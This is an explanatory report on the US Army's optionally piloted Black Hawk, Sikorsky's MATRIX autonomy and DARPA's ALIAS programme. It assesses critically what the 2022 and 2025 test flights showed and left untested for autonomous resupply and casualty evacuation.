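# The US Army's Optionally Piloted Black Hawk and the DARPA ALIAS Autonomy Tests

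## What is the optionally piloted Black Hawk, and how does it fly without a crew?

The optionally piloted Black Hawk is a converted US Army helicopter that can fly with two pilots, one pilot or nobody on board. The ordinary Black Hawk (UH-60) is a twin-engine utility helicopter that carries troops, cargo and wounded soldiers. Sikorsky, a Connecticut company now owned by Lockheed Martin, makes it. Sikorsky also developed MATRIX, the autonomy system that flies the converted helicopter, working with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research. DARPA's programme was called ALIAS, for Aircrew Labor In-Cockpit Automation System. The test aircraft is an old UH-60A that Sikorsky calls its Optionally Piloted Vehicle, or OPV. It first flew with nobody on board in February 2022.

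The Army is interested in the helicopter mainly for contested logistics, its term for supplying troops where an enemy can attack the supply routes. Flying without a crew puts fewer lives at risk, and the helicopter might carry wounded soldiers on the return flight. If a patient flew alone, the flight would be casualty evacuation (CASEVAC), which uses any available vehicle and provides no medical care on the way. It would not qualify as medical evacuation (MEDEVAC), which uses medically equipped transport and provides care on the way.

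Much of the public record comes from Project Convergence, a series of large experiments in which the Army tests fairly mature technology in realistic combat scenarios. Army Futures Command, then the service's modernisation headquarters, ran the experiments. The Army deactivated the command in October 2025 and merged it into a new Transformation and Training Command, according to Breaking Defense's *Army sunsets Futures Command, activates Transformation, Training Command* (2025).

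### What ALIAS set out to build

DARPA started ALIAS to reduce pilots' workload rather than to fly helicopters without a crew. According to its 2014 launch announcement, *ALIAS Seeks to Provide Portable, Flexible Advanced Autopilot Capabilities*, pilots of older military aircraft face complicated controls and can become overwhelmed in an emergency, while new avionics can cost tens of millions of dollars per aircraft. The agency wanted a removable kit that would fly a planned mission from take-off to landing, handle system failures, and allow a smaller crew. Daniel Patt, the programme manager, called it a "full-time automated assistant" and expected the pilot to become a mission supervisor.

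That left contractors with a difficult engineering job. The kit had to operate an existing aircraft's controls without extensive modifications and adapt quickly to the procedures and flight characteristics of a new aircraft type. It also needed an interface that let a person give broad orders without having to monitor details such as altitude.

Sikorsky's MATRIX software and the idea of a pilotless supply Black Hawk are both older than DARPA's ALIAS programme. Sikorsky unveiled MATRIX in August 2013. In March 2014, a month before DARPA announced ALIAS, it flew a different Black Hawk with the Army as an optionally piloted cargo demonstrator, as described in Lockheed Martin's *Optionally Piloted Black Hawk Demonstrator Helicopter Takes Successful First Flight* (2014).

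In *ALIAS Prepares for Accelerated Take-Off* (2015), DARPA announced that it had awarded the first ALIAS contracts to Aurora Flight Sciences, Lockheed Martin and Sikorsky. Lockheed Martin bought Sikorsky later that year. Aurora proposed a robotic copilot that would share the cockpit with one human, and Duke University's *Task Allocation for ALIAS* compares this robot to R2-D2. Sikorsky instead put its equipment under the cabin floor and connected it to the aircraft's own mechanical, electrical and diagnostic systems. Sikorsky completed the first phase with a 30-mile flight across Connecticut in an S-76 commercial helicopter. An operator planned and ran the flight from a tablet.

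In the second phase, each of the two firms flew its system on two aircraft. DARPA's *ALIAS Pushes the Envelope on Aircraft Automation* (2016) reports that fitting and removing the kit did not affect airworthiness, which was DARPA's original aim for the programme. Tests of how the system responds to failures took place on the ground, with simulated faults. DARPA then picked Sikorsky for the third phase.

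Sikorsky's main test aircraft in these years was SARA, the Sikorsky Autonomy Research Aircraft, a modified S-76B that had been flying since 2013. In October 2018, Army pilots operated it at Fort Eustis, Virginia, the first people from outside the company to do so. One of them, Lt. Col. Carl Ott, spent an hour on low-level flight, landings in confined areas and wire avoidance, using a tablet he had first handled three days earlier, according to DARPA (2018). Lockheed Martin's *U.S. Army Pilots Fly Autonomous Sikorsky Helicopter in First-of-its-Kind Demonstration* (2018) reports that SARA detected real obstacles, including wires, towers and moving vehicles, with cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. The helicopter also used lidar to choose a safe place to land. This account comes from the company that ran the demonstration, although Army officers were in the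 cockpit.

### Replacing the controls

DARPA chose the Black Hawk for the full version because Black Hawks make up the Army's largest fleet. The converted UH-60A first flew on 29 May 2019. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky Flies Black Hawk with Optionally Piloted Vehicle Technology* (2019) describes the aircraft's kit as Sikorsky's first to completely remove the mechanical flight controls.

In a standard UH-60A, the pilot's stick and pedals move mechanical linkages connected to hydraulic actuators, which change the pitch of the rotor blades. Fly-by-wire replaces those linkages with sensors that read the stick's position and a computer that interprets the signal and commands the actuators. The rotor responds in much the same way whether the command comes from the pilot's stick or from route-planning software. The computer also has full authority, meaning it can move the controls through their whole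 range, while stability systems on older helicopters can typically move them through only a small part of it.

Autonomy does not strictly require replacing the control system. SARA flies under MATRIX and still has conventional, hydraulically boosted controls. But how well the autonomy works depends on the controls the software operates. In AIN's *Sikorsky Looks To Future with Matrix* (2022), Igor Cherepinsky, director of Sikorsky Innovations, compared the kit to lane assist in cars, which works well with some steering systems and poorly with others. Because the Black Hawk conversion replaces the entire control system, which is impractical to swap between missions, it looks little like the drop-in, removable kit of 2014.

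Sikorsky brought the new controls in gradually. Chief test pilot Mark Ward described three modes in Vertical's *Sikorsky ratchets up robotic control of Black Hawk*:

- In direct mode the helicopter responds much as an ordinary Black Hawk does, with some stabilisation. Sikorsky meant this as a service or emergency mode.
- In "rate command attitude hold", moving the stick sets how fast the helicopter pitches or rolls, and letting go makes it hold the attitude it has reached.
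- In the full authority control scheme, the stick sets a value such as airspeed, altitude or heading, and the computer maintains it.

A button switches the aircraft from one mode to the next. At full autonomy, the highest level on the same scale, the computer chooses the values as well as holding them. At the time of Ward's account, the aircraft had flown 54.5 hours and reached 150 knots.

Sikorsky had planned a flight with no pilots for 2020, but the flight it announced in March 2021 still had a safety pilot in the cockpit, ready to take over. Ward commanded the OPV Black Hawk by tablet from take-off to landing, and the helicopter steered around two sets of obstacles. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Fly OPV Black Hawk With Supervised Autonomy* (2021) says these obstacles were simulated, so the flight tested the route planning and the controls but was a weaker test of the sensors than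 SARA had faced in 2018.

### Project Convergence 21

The Army tested the helicopter in a simulated air assault at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, in autumn 2021. Its task was to resupply soldiers surrounded by the enemy. The War Zone's *Pilotless UH-60 Black Hawk Trialed In Recent U.S. Army Test* reports that safety pilots sat in the cockpit but did not handle the controls. Breaking Defense's *Robotic vehicles, drones coordinate recon at Army's Project Convergence 21* (2021) called the aircraft "remote-controlled", which is misleading because the onboard computer flew it.

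Maj. Gen. Walter Rugen, who led the Army's work on future helicopters, was impressed mostly by the Black Hawk's size. He told Breaking Defense that he had not seen a drone match its combination of cargo and range. His comment supports converting a large helicopter, but it is little evidence of how well the autonomy worked. A flight with two qualified pilots aboard could not show how the system would perform without them. In *Army's pilotless robot Black Hawk flight pushed to Feb*, published in December, Parsons (2021) reported that every flight since 2019 had carried safety pilots.

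Rugen also described the use that interests medics, in which an empty Black Hawk flies into a dangerous area, drops off supplies and leaves with the wounded. Parsons calls this medical evacuation, though by the definitions above it is CASEVAC. Defense Department policy at the time prohibited carrying troops without pilots in the cockpit, and Rugen said that changing it was "way above my pay grade".

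### How a flight works

To prepare the helicopter to fly with nobody aboard, a pilot lands or parks it, turns a cockpit switch from two to zero and gets out. Lockheed Martin's *Safe, Reliable, and Uninhabited* (2022) describes how, in February 2022, the aircraft then ran its own pre-flight checklist, started its engines and took off. Afterwards the pilots climbed back in, turned the switch to two and taxied away. The same helicopter can also fly with a single pilot, with MATRIX doing much of a copilot's work.

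An operator starts the mission by entering a goal on a tablet, such as a destination, along with any constraints. The flight computer then works out a route that takes account of distance and terrain. The best public description of the next step comes from NASA, which tested collision-avoidance and route-planning software on both Sikorsky helicopters between 2022 and 2023. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) describes a program called the Autonomy Mission Manager, which accepts commands and passes them to the vehicle management computer. In the NASA flights, those commands were four-dimensional trajectories, or paths through latitude, longitude, altitude and time. MATRIX then flies the trajectory itself, whereas a simpler system would send settings to a conventional autopilot.

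Following a path on a schedule is harder than following the path alone, because the helicopter must catch up if wind slows it. In early flights of the campaign, the NASA team encountered what it called automation-induced oscillation, and its first published lesson was to weigh time-based trajectories against velocity-based ones. NASA's own software was generating the trajectories, so the problem can't be attributed to MATRIX alone, but it does show that the connection between a planner and a flight controller needs its own testing.

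During flight, the helicopter's navigation unit tracks its position and motion, while lidar and cameras scan for obstacles. The computer compares these data with the plan and changes the route where necessary. In war, an enemy can detect the light that lidar emits. Col. Andre' Abadie, one of the planners of Project Convergence 21, told Breaking Defense that it "lights me up like a Christmas tree". He was talking about ground vehicles, which move slowly and close to the enemy, but a helicopter landing beside surrounded troops would seem to have some of the same problem.

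An empty cockpit matters most when something fails. With a crew aboard, the system can hand control back to the pilots. Baccheschi and colleagues list several ways to disconnect the automation on the OPV Black Hawk, including a button on each pilot's stick and an automatic disconnection when the system detects a failure that could interfere with autonomous flight. NASA always flew the aircraft with a crew, so a human could take back the controls. With nobody aboard, the software has to deal with the failure itself. Cherepinsky told AIN that MATRIX runs through the aircraft's checklist continuously and can land promptly if it loses equipment the mission depends on. It also carries on if it loses contact with the operator, and replans if something goes wrong.

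### What the person still decides

The flight computer on the OPV Black Hawk can both work out the route and change it when conditions change. This is a more useful way to distinguish the aircraft from drones than whether a pilot steers from the ground over a radio link. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA Demonstrate Future Battlefield Logistics Missions with Autonomous Utility Helicopter* (2022) makes the usual comparison, saying that other uninhabited aircraft depend on a pilot on the ground while MATRIX gives control to the flight computer. But many drones follow a list of waypoints without anyone steering them.

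People still choose the mission, destination and constraints, and they can intervene during the flight. At Project Convergence 22, a ground operator with a radio and tablet redirected the empty helicopter, told it when to release its cargo and sent it to pick up a mock casualty. In a later demonstration, US Marine Corps staff used a tablet to order it to take off eight miles away and bring them a load, according to Lockheed Martin's *Demonstrating MATRIX Flight Autonomy to the U.S. Marine Corps* (2025). Sikorsky says a Marine with no pilot training could do this. Cherepinsky has ruled out using MATRIX for weapons decisions.

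### Rules or machine learning?

Cherepinsky told AIN that MATRIX does not rely on machine learning for critical flight decisions, those "where the failure would mean that something terrible would happen". That suggests it makes them with conventional planning and control, in which engineers write the rules and equations. His is the clearest statement on record about what kind of software flies the helicopter. Company publicity tends to mention "autonomy" and "AI" together without explaining which kind is used.

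The NASA account is consistent with this. Baccheschi and colleagues report that Sikorsky designed MATRIX to Level A of DO-178C, the strictest level of the aviation industry's software standard, which applies to code whose failure could be catastrophic. Level A requires developers to trace the code to written requirements and test its logic exhaustively, which is very hard to do with a trained neural network. This evidence is circumstantial, though, and Sikorsky was still working with the Federal Aviation Administration on certification in March 2022.

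Cherepinsky's assurance covers decisions but not perception, which means identifying wires, trucks and clear ground from lidar returns and camera images. Even if the flight computer follows its rules perfectly, the helicopter can still hit a wire that the sensors missed. Many engineers would use machine learning for perception, but it is not publicly known whether MATRIX does.

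## What did the 2022 flights test, and what did they leave untested?

The OPV Black Hawk flew with nobody aboard on at least five days in 2022: two in February at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, and three in October at Yuma Proving Ground. In February Sikorsky mainly had to show that the helicopter could start, fly and land with an empty cockpit. In October it carried cargo, and an operator on the ground changed its instructions during a flight.

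### Fort Campbell, February 2022

DARPA's *ALIAS equipped Black Hawk helicopter completes first uninhabited flight* (2022) reports 30 minutes of uninhabited flight on 5 February and another uninhabited flight on 7 February. Journalists who covered DARPA's press briefing gave different counts. Lambert (2022), in *No Pilots?*, lists three uninhabited flights: one of about 10 minutes on 5 February, the 30-minute flight later that day, and another on 7 February. Breaking Defense's *A robo-Black Hawk helicopter flew with no pilots for the first time* (2022) says safety pilots were aboard the 10-minute flight, which would leave two. Three is more likely, because Popular Science's *A Black Hawk helicopter flew for the first time without pilots* quotes Stuart Young, DARPA's programme manager, describing the short flight as "our first uninhabited flight".

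On that short flight the helicopter took off, flew forward, made some pedal turns (swinging its nose left or right) and landed. On the 30-minute flight, according to Lambert, it climbed to about 4,000 feet and flew faster than 100 knots. It then landed and shut itself down. Very little is public about the flight on 7 February.

Lockheed Martin described the pre-flight checks and engine start as fully autonomous. Trimble adds in *Debrief*, an Aviation Week article, that a ground operator used a tablet to complete the checklist and start both engines. Both accounts can be true if the operator gave the orders and the computer carried out the steps. "Fully autonomous" here evidently means that nobody was in the cockpit, though a person on the ground could still take part in the flight.

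In the most eye-catching part of the 30-minute flight, Sikorsky gave the flight computer simulated sensor data describing buildings in Manhattan. The real helicopter, flying in open air, changed course to avoid them.

Starting with simulated obstacles was sensible, since a wrong turn would have done no damage. The test showed whether the computer could replan quickly once it had the obstacles' locations and whether the helicopter could follow the new route, but not whether the sensors could find the obstacles. Real sensor data can be much messier, for instance when dust scatters the lidar's laser pulses or a thin wire reflects hardly any light back. Sikorsky had already flown this helicopter around simulated obstacles in March 2021, so the main advance in February 2022 was doing it with nobody in the cockpit.

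The flights also did not show what happens when equipment fails with nobody aboard. DARPA's announcement lists handling aircraft system failures among the aims of ALIAS, but none of the published accounts describes a real or simulated failure during the February flights.

### Todd's condition

DARPA planned to finish ALIAS by September 2022 and pass the technology to the Army. Young told Breaking Defense that he wanted the Army to build trust in it under operationally relevant conditions. The next big opportunity was the Technology Gateway, a new event at Project Convergence 22 (PC22) for trying out products from industry. It ran at Yuma from 19 September to 18 October and featured technology from 35 companies, according to Aviation Today.

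The Black Hawk carried safety pilots at Project Convergence 21, and Lt. Gen. Thomas Todd, Army Futures Command's deputy commander for acquisition and systems, wanted the experiments to "take a step every year". Breaking Defense's *At Project Convergence, Army doubles down on 'fully autonomous' Black Hawk experiments* quotes his condition for the helicopter's return: "don't even bring it if it can't be flown fully autonomous".

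The 2022 flights were better evidence than those of 2021 because the cockpit was empty. With no pilot aboard to take over, the helicopter would have been lost if MATRIX and the ground operator had failed to bring it back.

But the condition Todd described to reporters was only about who was on board. It didn't require bad weather, a heavy load or an opponent trying to interfere. A company that has to fly its only such Black Hawk with no one aboard in front of a customer has good reason to choose missions it expects to complete. In Army Futures Command's *Project Convergence 2022 to demonstrate futuristic joint, multinational warfighting technologies* (2022), Todd described the Gateway, which wasn't an acceptance test, as a chance to see "what's in the realm of the possible" and to inform possible future requirements.

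### Carrying blood through a valley

The helicopter made three flights at Yuma, on 12, 14 and 18 October, totaling 2.4 hours. On one, it carried 400 units of real and simulated blood, weighing 500 pounds, for 83 miles in 50 minutes. Lockheed Martin's *Sikorsky and DARPA's Autonomous Black Hawk Flies Logistics and Rescue Missions* (2022) says that the helicopter descended into a valley 40 miles from its take-off point and flew there as low as 200 feet above the ground at 100 knots.

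Lockheed Martin converts the 83 miles to 133 kilometres, so these are statute miles, equal to about 72 nautical miles. Covering that distance in 50 minutes gives an average of about 87 knots, against the quoted 100. At a steady 100 knots the trip would take 43 minutes, which leaves a plausible seven minutes for taking off, speeding up, slowing down and landing. Wind may also have contributed to the difference, because the 100 knots is the helicopter's speed through the air. The flight wasn't a test of speed, as the same helicopter had already reached 150 knots with pilots aboard.

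Lockheed Martin says the flight covered 83 miles but gives no landing point, so it is unclear how far away the helicopter could have delivered the blood. If it flew out and back, the farthest possible delivery point on that route was a little over 40 miles away. That distance would still be useful on a battlefield, but it is half the headline figure.

Flying at 200 feet was probably the most demanding part of the trip. At 100 knots a helicopter covers about 169 feet a second, so it has little time to recover from a navigation error near the side of a valley. The flight is good evidence that MATRIX could follow a path close to real terrain with nobody aboard to correct it. But a computer can plan such a path from a stored map, and Lockheed Martin doesn't report that the sensors found anything missing from the map.

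The helicopter flew low so that the valley would block an enemy's view of it. Whether this worked is unknown, because there is no report of anyone trying to track the helicopter with radar or other sensors.

The blood travelled in 14 boxes, packed in ice and fastened to the cabin floor. A Sikorsky spokesperson told The War Zone that it arrived without loss or degradation. Rough handling or heat can damage blood cells, so this was worth checking. But in its public accounts, Sikorsky doesn't explain who examined the blood, what they measured, or how many of the 400 units were real. A smooth 50-minute flight in iced boxes also seems a fairly gentle test, and the packing may have protected the blood as much as the autonomous flying did.

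### The sling load and the manikin

On a combined supply and rescue mission, the helicopter took off with its heavier cargo, a 2,600-pound load, hanging beneath it on a 40-foot sling. It flew at 100 knots for 30 minutes, or about 50 nautical miles.

A sling load tests the flight controls in a way that boxes on the cabin floor do not, because it swings like a pendulum and pulls on the helicopter. A simple pendulum 40 feet long takes about seven seconds to swing out and back, and a pilot or computer that corrects at the wrong point in the swing can make the swinging worse. The completed trip showed that MATRIX could manage this load for half an hour.

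The Yuma flights didn't test whether MATRIX can handle much heavier loads, though it may well be able to. Todd told The War Zone that the Army wanted to lift cargo up to at least the Black Hawk's capacity of 9,000 pounds. The load at Yuma weighed 2,600 pounds, about 29% of that. C4ISRNET gives the helicopter's own weight as 14,000 pounds, so the Yuma load weighed about a fifth as much as the helicopter. A 9,000-pound load would weigh nearly two-thirds as much as the helicopter, pull on it much harder and leave the engines with less power to spare.

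Defense One's *The Military's Network Warfare Experiment Scaled Up This Year* (2022) gives a second figure for the cargo the autonomous Black Hawk delivered, more than 3,000 pounds. The simplest explanation is that someone added the 2,600 pounds of slung cargo to the 500 pounds of blood, which makes 3,100. The number may also have come from the Army's plan, which Lacdan's *Army to test robotic vehicles on land and sea during PC 22* (2022) gave as up to 3,000 pounds. Even if the helicopter carried slightly more than 3,000 pounds on a single flight, that was only about a third of its capacity.

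As the helicopter approached the landing zone, a ground operator took control using a secure radio and a tablet. The exercise scenario included a threat near the landing zone that had to be dealt with. The operator told the helicopter to release its load and land nearby, where people loaded a manikin on a stretcher into the cabin. The operator then sent the helicopter to a field hospital. On the way, a patient-monitoring system called BATDOK relayed the manikin's vital signs to medical staff through the helicopter's communications system. A manikin has no pulse or blood pressure, so this tested the data link but could not show how a real patient would fare.

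The most interesting event at Yuma was the change of plan, when a person gave an empty helicopter a new job partway through a mission and the helicopter did it. Supply flights in war often can't go as planned. But the threat was invented for the exercise, and a human decided how to respond to it. The operator was probably also a specialist. Lockheed Martin's *US Soldier Becomes First to Plan and Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025) describes an August 2025 exercise as the first time a soldier had full control of the helicopter "instead of a trained test pilot or engineer". The Yuma flights are therefore weak evidence of how well an ordinary soldier would manage the same task, especially under fire.

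The helicopter also took off with the sling already attached. Soldiers first hooked a load onto it during an autonomous hover in the same 2025 exercise, according to The War Zone's *Pilot-Optional UH-60 Black Hawk Put To The Test In U.S. Military Exercise*.

Lockheed Martin describes only two of the three October flights, the 50-minute blood flight and the combined mission. The three flights totaled 2.4 hours, so the combined mission and the undescribed flight together lasted 94 minutes. The undescribed flight may have been a rehearsal or a repeat. A successful repeat would be modest evidence of reliability.

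### Who reported the results

Nearly all of these details come from Sikorsky and its parent company, which hoped the Army would adopt the system. When the company announced the results, Igor Cherepinsky of Sikorsky said MATRIX was "ready now for transition to the Army". Trade coverage such as AIN's *Autonomous Black Hawk Flies Resupply, Medevac Missions* (2022) follows the company's press release closely, so it isn't independent confirmation. Army officials were less specific. Maj. Gen. Miles Brown, whose command hosted the Gateway, told reporters that the helicopter was carrying medical and logistics "packages" and did not elaborate, according to Breaking Defense.

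In a short account published by the Army, *U.S. Army Yuma Proving Ground has been at the forefront*, Schauer (2023) writes that the helicopter flew "complex simulated missions" without a safety pilot and performed the low-level manoeuvres that pilots use in combat areas. This supports the central claim that the cockpit was empty, but the account includes no distances, weights or times. No Army evaluation of the flights appears to be public.

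Schauer also calls the payloads and complexity of the missions unprecedented for a fully autonomous UH-60, and Todd had similarly said that the Army had not previously seen such ranges and payloads. Both remarks are easy to believe, but there was little to surpass, since the longest known uninhabited flight by a Black Hawk before October had lasted about 30 minutes.

According to Schauer, the Army divided PC22 between developmental and operational testing sites. Yuma specialises in developmental testing, which checks whether a system works as its designers intended. Fort Irwin and Camp Pendleton, both in California, hosted the operational parts, in which troops use equipment in a realistic campaign. The War Zone reported that the Black Hawk was due to take part in the later exercises without safety pilots, but the three PC22 flights that Sikorsky described all took place at Yuma.

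### Conditions missing from the record

The Army wants this helicopter for flights that would be too dangerous for a crew, but the published accounts of the 2022 flights describe very few of those dangers. The weather was clear for the 30-minute flight at Fort Campbell. The accounts of the October flights don't mention rain, fog or low cloud, and Todd spoke of flying with no visibility as something the Army hoped to do. The accounts also don't mention brownout, in which a helicopter's downwash raises so much dust that the crew can't see the ground. Brownout is a familiar hazard in deserts like the one around Yuma, and the dust can also interfere with cameras and lidar.

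There is no report of jamming in either month. The rescue depended on a radio link, which evidently worked. Sikorsky says that MATRIX can continue a mission after losing contact with its operator, but no account describes anyone cutting the link on purpose. There are also no reports of anyone interfering with satellite navigation, firing at the helicopter or simulating damage to it.

The record on obstacles is only slightly better. Sikorsky's older research helicopter, SARA, had detected real wires and towers in 2018 with Army pilots aboard. For the uninhabited Black Hawk, the published accounts mention no obstacles except the terrain and the simulated buildings. They also leave unclear whether anyone had surveyed the spot where it collected the manikin, though an operator was waiting there, so people had at least seen the ground before the helicopter landed. Lockheed Martin described an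 "unimproved landing site" in the 2025 exercise, but a safety pilot was aboard for those flights.

Sikorsky didn't show that the helicopter could keep up a busy schedule either. It made three flights in seven days at Yuma, and on its busiest day, 5 February, it probably flew twice. Troops who are cut off might need several deliveries a day, with someone refuelling and reloading the helicopter each time.

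The flights were also too few to show much about reliability. If serious failures happen at a constant average rate *r* per hour, the chance of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−*rt*), which falls to 5% when *rt* is about 3. Even if nothing went wrong in the 2.4 hours at Yuma, that would rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3 ÷ 2.4, or 1.25 failures an hour (one every 48 minutes).

MATRIX is almost certainly far more reliable than that, but the evidence has to come from elsewhere. The Army measures serious aviation accidents per 100,000 flight hours. By the same arithmetic, demonstrating a rate below one per 100,000 would take about 300,000 hours without an accident. No test programme could fly that much, so engineers also analyse the software and test components on the ground. The helicopter's many hours with safety pilots aboard could provide further evidence if Sikorsky published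 how often those pilots had to take over.

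## How well does the evidence support the claims about resupply and medical evacuation?

### Flying in zero visibility

Lt. Gen. Todd made the most ambitious claim for uncrewed resupply at Project Convergence 22. According to The War Zone, he told reporters that the Army finds it hard to launch crewed aircraft in "zero-zero weather", when cloud reaches the ground and pilots can see nothing ahead, and that he didn't want weather to stop supplies from reaching soldiers. Lockheed Martin, Sikorsky's parent company, makes a milder claim in *U.S. Soldier Becomes First To Plan And Execute Autonomous Black Hawk Missions* (2025), which promotes MATRIX for missions in "dangerous or low-visibility areas".

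Todd's argument was mostly about how much risk a commander can accept. A commander can more easily send an empty helicopter into a storm than one with a crew, because a crash would kill nobody on board. That is true, but removing the crew doesn't make the flight less likely to fail, and the soldiers waiting for ammunition still need the helicopter to arrive.

MATRIX might well cope with part of the problem, because satellite navigation works in fog and a flight computer doesn't need a visible horizon to keep a helicopter level. Landing is harder, because fog scatters lidar pulses and obscures the view of ordinary cameras, so the helicopter may have no way to check that the ground is clear. The closest precedent is the K-MAX, an uncrewed cargo helicopter that the Marine Corps used in Afghanistan. Defense One's *Marines’ trail-blazing unmanned helicopter returns home* (2014) reports that it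 could fly in some weather unsuitable for crewed flight, but it could also lower its cargo on a sling without landing. None of the published accounts describes the OPV Black Hawk flying in fog, low cloud or a storm, so this claim is not yet shown.

### Delivering supplies under threat

The 2022 flights showed that a Black Hawk can fly without risking a crew. Todd also hoped the supplies would get through when an enemy tried to stop them. The best evidence for that comes from the K-MAX.

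Kaman Aerospace built the K-MAX as a crewed helicopter for logging. Lockheed Martin converted it to fly with or without a pilot and to carry up to 6,000 pounds. It could follow a GPS route to a set destination, or an operator could fly it remotely. On 17 December 2011, a K-MAX flew its first mission in Afghanistan, carrying about 3,500 pounds of food and supplies from Camp Dwyer to Combat Outpost Payne. The Marines had planned a six-month trial but repeatedly asked to extend it. By 2014, the two helicopters had flown more than 1,950 sorties in 2,150 hours and delivered 4.5 million pounds of cargo, according to Defense One. That is an average of about 2,300 pounds and a little over an hour per sortie.

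Some of these deliveries were the kind the Army has in mind. In January 2013, a K-MAX made three runs to a Marine outpost near Shurakay, in Helmand province, that was running out of ammunition. The road was too dangerous for a convoy, and enough Taliban fighters were nearby to put a helicopter crew at serious risk. But the Taliban had no radar-guided missiles and little ability to jam GPS or radio links, so the K-MAX never faced the kind of opponent that now worries Army planners.

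The K-MAX also crashed once without anyone interfering, on 5 June 2013, while bringing rations to an outpost. It met a tailwind instead of the 15 mph headwind its operators expected. *Why pilots couldn't stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing* (Lamoth, 2014) reports the Marine Corps investigators' finding that the operators tried to turn the helicopter into the wind, but the 2,000-pound load beneath it swung more and more until it pulled the aircraft down. The investigators thought the crash was preventable because the operators had intervened too slowly, and people near the landing zone hadn't sent them an updated weather report or warned them that the helicopter was out of control.

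Load swing matters for the Black Hawk because it carried its heaviest loads on a sling. Its newer flight controls may be better at damping the swing, but one smooth trip at Yuma can't show whether they would cope with a sudden change of wind.

One crash in roughly 2,150 hours is a rate of about 47 per 100,000 hours, though with only one crash, the true rate could be five times higher or a small fraction of that. An army would be unlikely to accept a rate of 47 for helicopters that carry people. That rate may be well worth accepting for cargo, since nobody was hurt and the flights kept convoys off roads with many bombs.

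Even so, the Marine Corps didn't buy more. Marine Corps Times (2014) reported that the helicopters were going into storage and that the Corps had not begun to make the K-MAX a programme of record, meaning one with a settled place in the budget. In 2019, Kaman was preparing to return the pair to flight with newer autonomy equipment (AIN, *Marines Reactivating Unmanned Kaman K-Max Helicopters*, 2019). The Marines reactivated them in 2021, but Kaman announced in January 2023 that it would stop making the K-MAX because of low demand, according to Rosenberg (2023). Nearly three years of useful work in a war was not enough to get an uncrewed cargo helicopter adopted, though this doesn't mean that the helicopter performed badly.

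The evidence partly supports the claim that helicopters can deliver supplies under threat without risking a crew. The K-MAX did this under threat from insurgents, but the OPV Black Hawk has never flown in a war, and nobody has publicly tested it against jamming or air defences.

### Can a soldier who isn't a pilot use it?

Ramsey Bentley, who works on business development at Sikorsky, told The War Zone, "It really takes an operator, not a pilot." He based this on Northern Strike 25-2, a National Guard exercise in Michigan in August 2025. Sikorsky took the OPV Black Hawk there with DARPA and the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency, the Pentagon body that works to recover isolated or captured troops.

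A National Guard sergeant first class who was not an aviator learned to use the tablet in less than an hour. From a Coast Guard boat on Lake Huron, he planned a delivery of food and water and ordered the helicopter to fly it from 70 nautical miles away. After people unloaded the cargo, he had the helicopter fly oval circuits over the lake while soldiers in the cabin dropped two loads by parachute from different heights.

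The other flights mainly involved slung cargo. The helicopter hovered while soldiers beneath it attached a 2,900-pound water tank on wheels. It then made six more hovering hookups to move launch tubes for HIMARS, a truck-mounted rocket launcher. Finally, a soldier riding in the helicopter directed it to a rough landing site, where it parked tail to tail with a crewed Black Hawk so that people could move a simulated patient between them.

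| Mission | Who gave the orders | Who was aboard |
|---|---|---|
| Food and water delivery, then two parachute drops | Sergeant on a Coast Guard boat | Safety pilot; soldiers in the cabin for the drops |
| Water tank hookup | Not reported | Safety pilot; any others not reported |
| Six hookups of launch tubes | Not reported | Safety pilot; any others not reported |
| Simulated patient transfer | Soldier inside the helicopter | Safety pilot and that soldier; any others not reported |

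Lockheed Martin's announcement didn't mention the safety pilot, but The War Zone reported that one was aboard on every sortie, partly because the exercise took place in civilian-managed airspace, where strict rules limit uncrewed flight. A photo caption in the same outlet described the launch tubes as empty. Loaded tubes are much heavier, so the hookups were better evidence of a steady hover than of lifting power.

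There is little independent evidence beyond this. The War Zone's article relies largely on interviews with Bentley and Sikorsky's chief engineer. *DARPA tests autonomous UH-60M Black Hawk at Northern Strike 25-2* (Stephan, 2025) is a Michigan National Guard photograph with a caption. The caption confirms that DARPA tested the helicopter at Camp Grayling on 3 August but gives no results. It also labels the UH-60A a UH-60M, probably by mistake.

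Still, the exercise is better evidence about ordinary users than anything from 2022. If a sergeant can learn to plan a route and order a delivery in an hour, the interface must be fairly simple. MATRIX is especially useful for hookups. Bentley said that human pilots take years to learn to hover over a load they can't see, usually with a crew chief leaning out to guide them, while MATRIX holds the height the operator asks for.

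An hour's training probably can't teach soldiers to recognise trouble. The K-MAX crashed with Lockheed contractors at the controls and a Marine lieutenant in command, and even they reacted too late. MATRIX is supposed to need less human intervention, but at Northern Strike a qualified pilot was there in case it needed help. Neither Lockheed Martin nor The War Zone reports whether the safety pilot ever had to step in, or how many soldiers tried the tablet and found it difficult. Soldiers who aren't pilots have been shown to be able to give the orders on a normal flight, but nobody has shown that they can manage alone when a flight goes wrong.

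### Why moving a manikin isn't MEDEVAC

Lockheed Martin calls the patient transfer in Michigan an "autonomous MEDEVAC recovery", and trade headlines used the same term for the 2022 manikin flight. Fricks, the Army colonel who ran the division planning future medical evacuation, more carefully describes the 2022 flight as a simulated CASEVAC in *Casualty Evacuation and the Army of 2030/2040* (2023).

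The practical difference is care during the flight. A living patient may stop breathing, bleed through a dressing or panic when left alone in a dark cabin. The monitoring equipment on the 2022 flight would let doctors see a real patient getting worse, but they couldn't treat the patient until the helicopter landed.

The Michigan transfer resembles Fricks's suggestion that a non-medical aircraft carry the wounded to a place where MEDEVAC can take over. An uncrewed Black Hawk could fly the most dangerous leg while the medics wait somewhere safer.

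### The medical objection

The Army Medical Department Center and School issued memoranda against uncrewed casualty evacuation in 2006, 2009 and 2013, long before Sikorsky's helicopter could do it. The 2013 memorandum, quoted in *Left Behind* (Scharre, 2014), allowed a robot to move a wounded soldier a short distance out of danger, but no further, because "medical personnel must accompany patients". It also required an aircraft carrying people without a pilot to be at least as safe as one with a pilot.

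Scharre, a former Army Ranger who had worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon, agreed that an army should send a medic on a MEDEVAC flight if it can. But he thought it "insane" to apply the same rule to CASEVAC, which commanders use when no medical aircraft is available. He argued that a patient might do better on a short flight alone than waiting hours in the field, even with a medic, and he wanted the commander on the spot to make that choice. He also cited a 2012 NATO study that had found no reason for a blanket ban.

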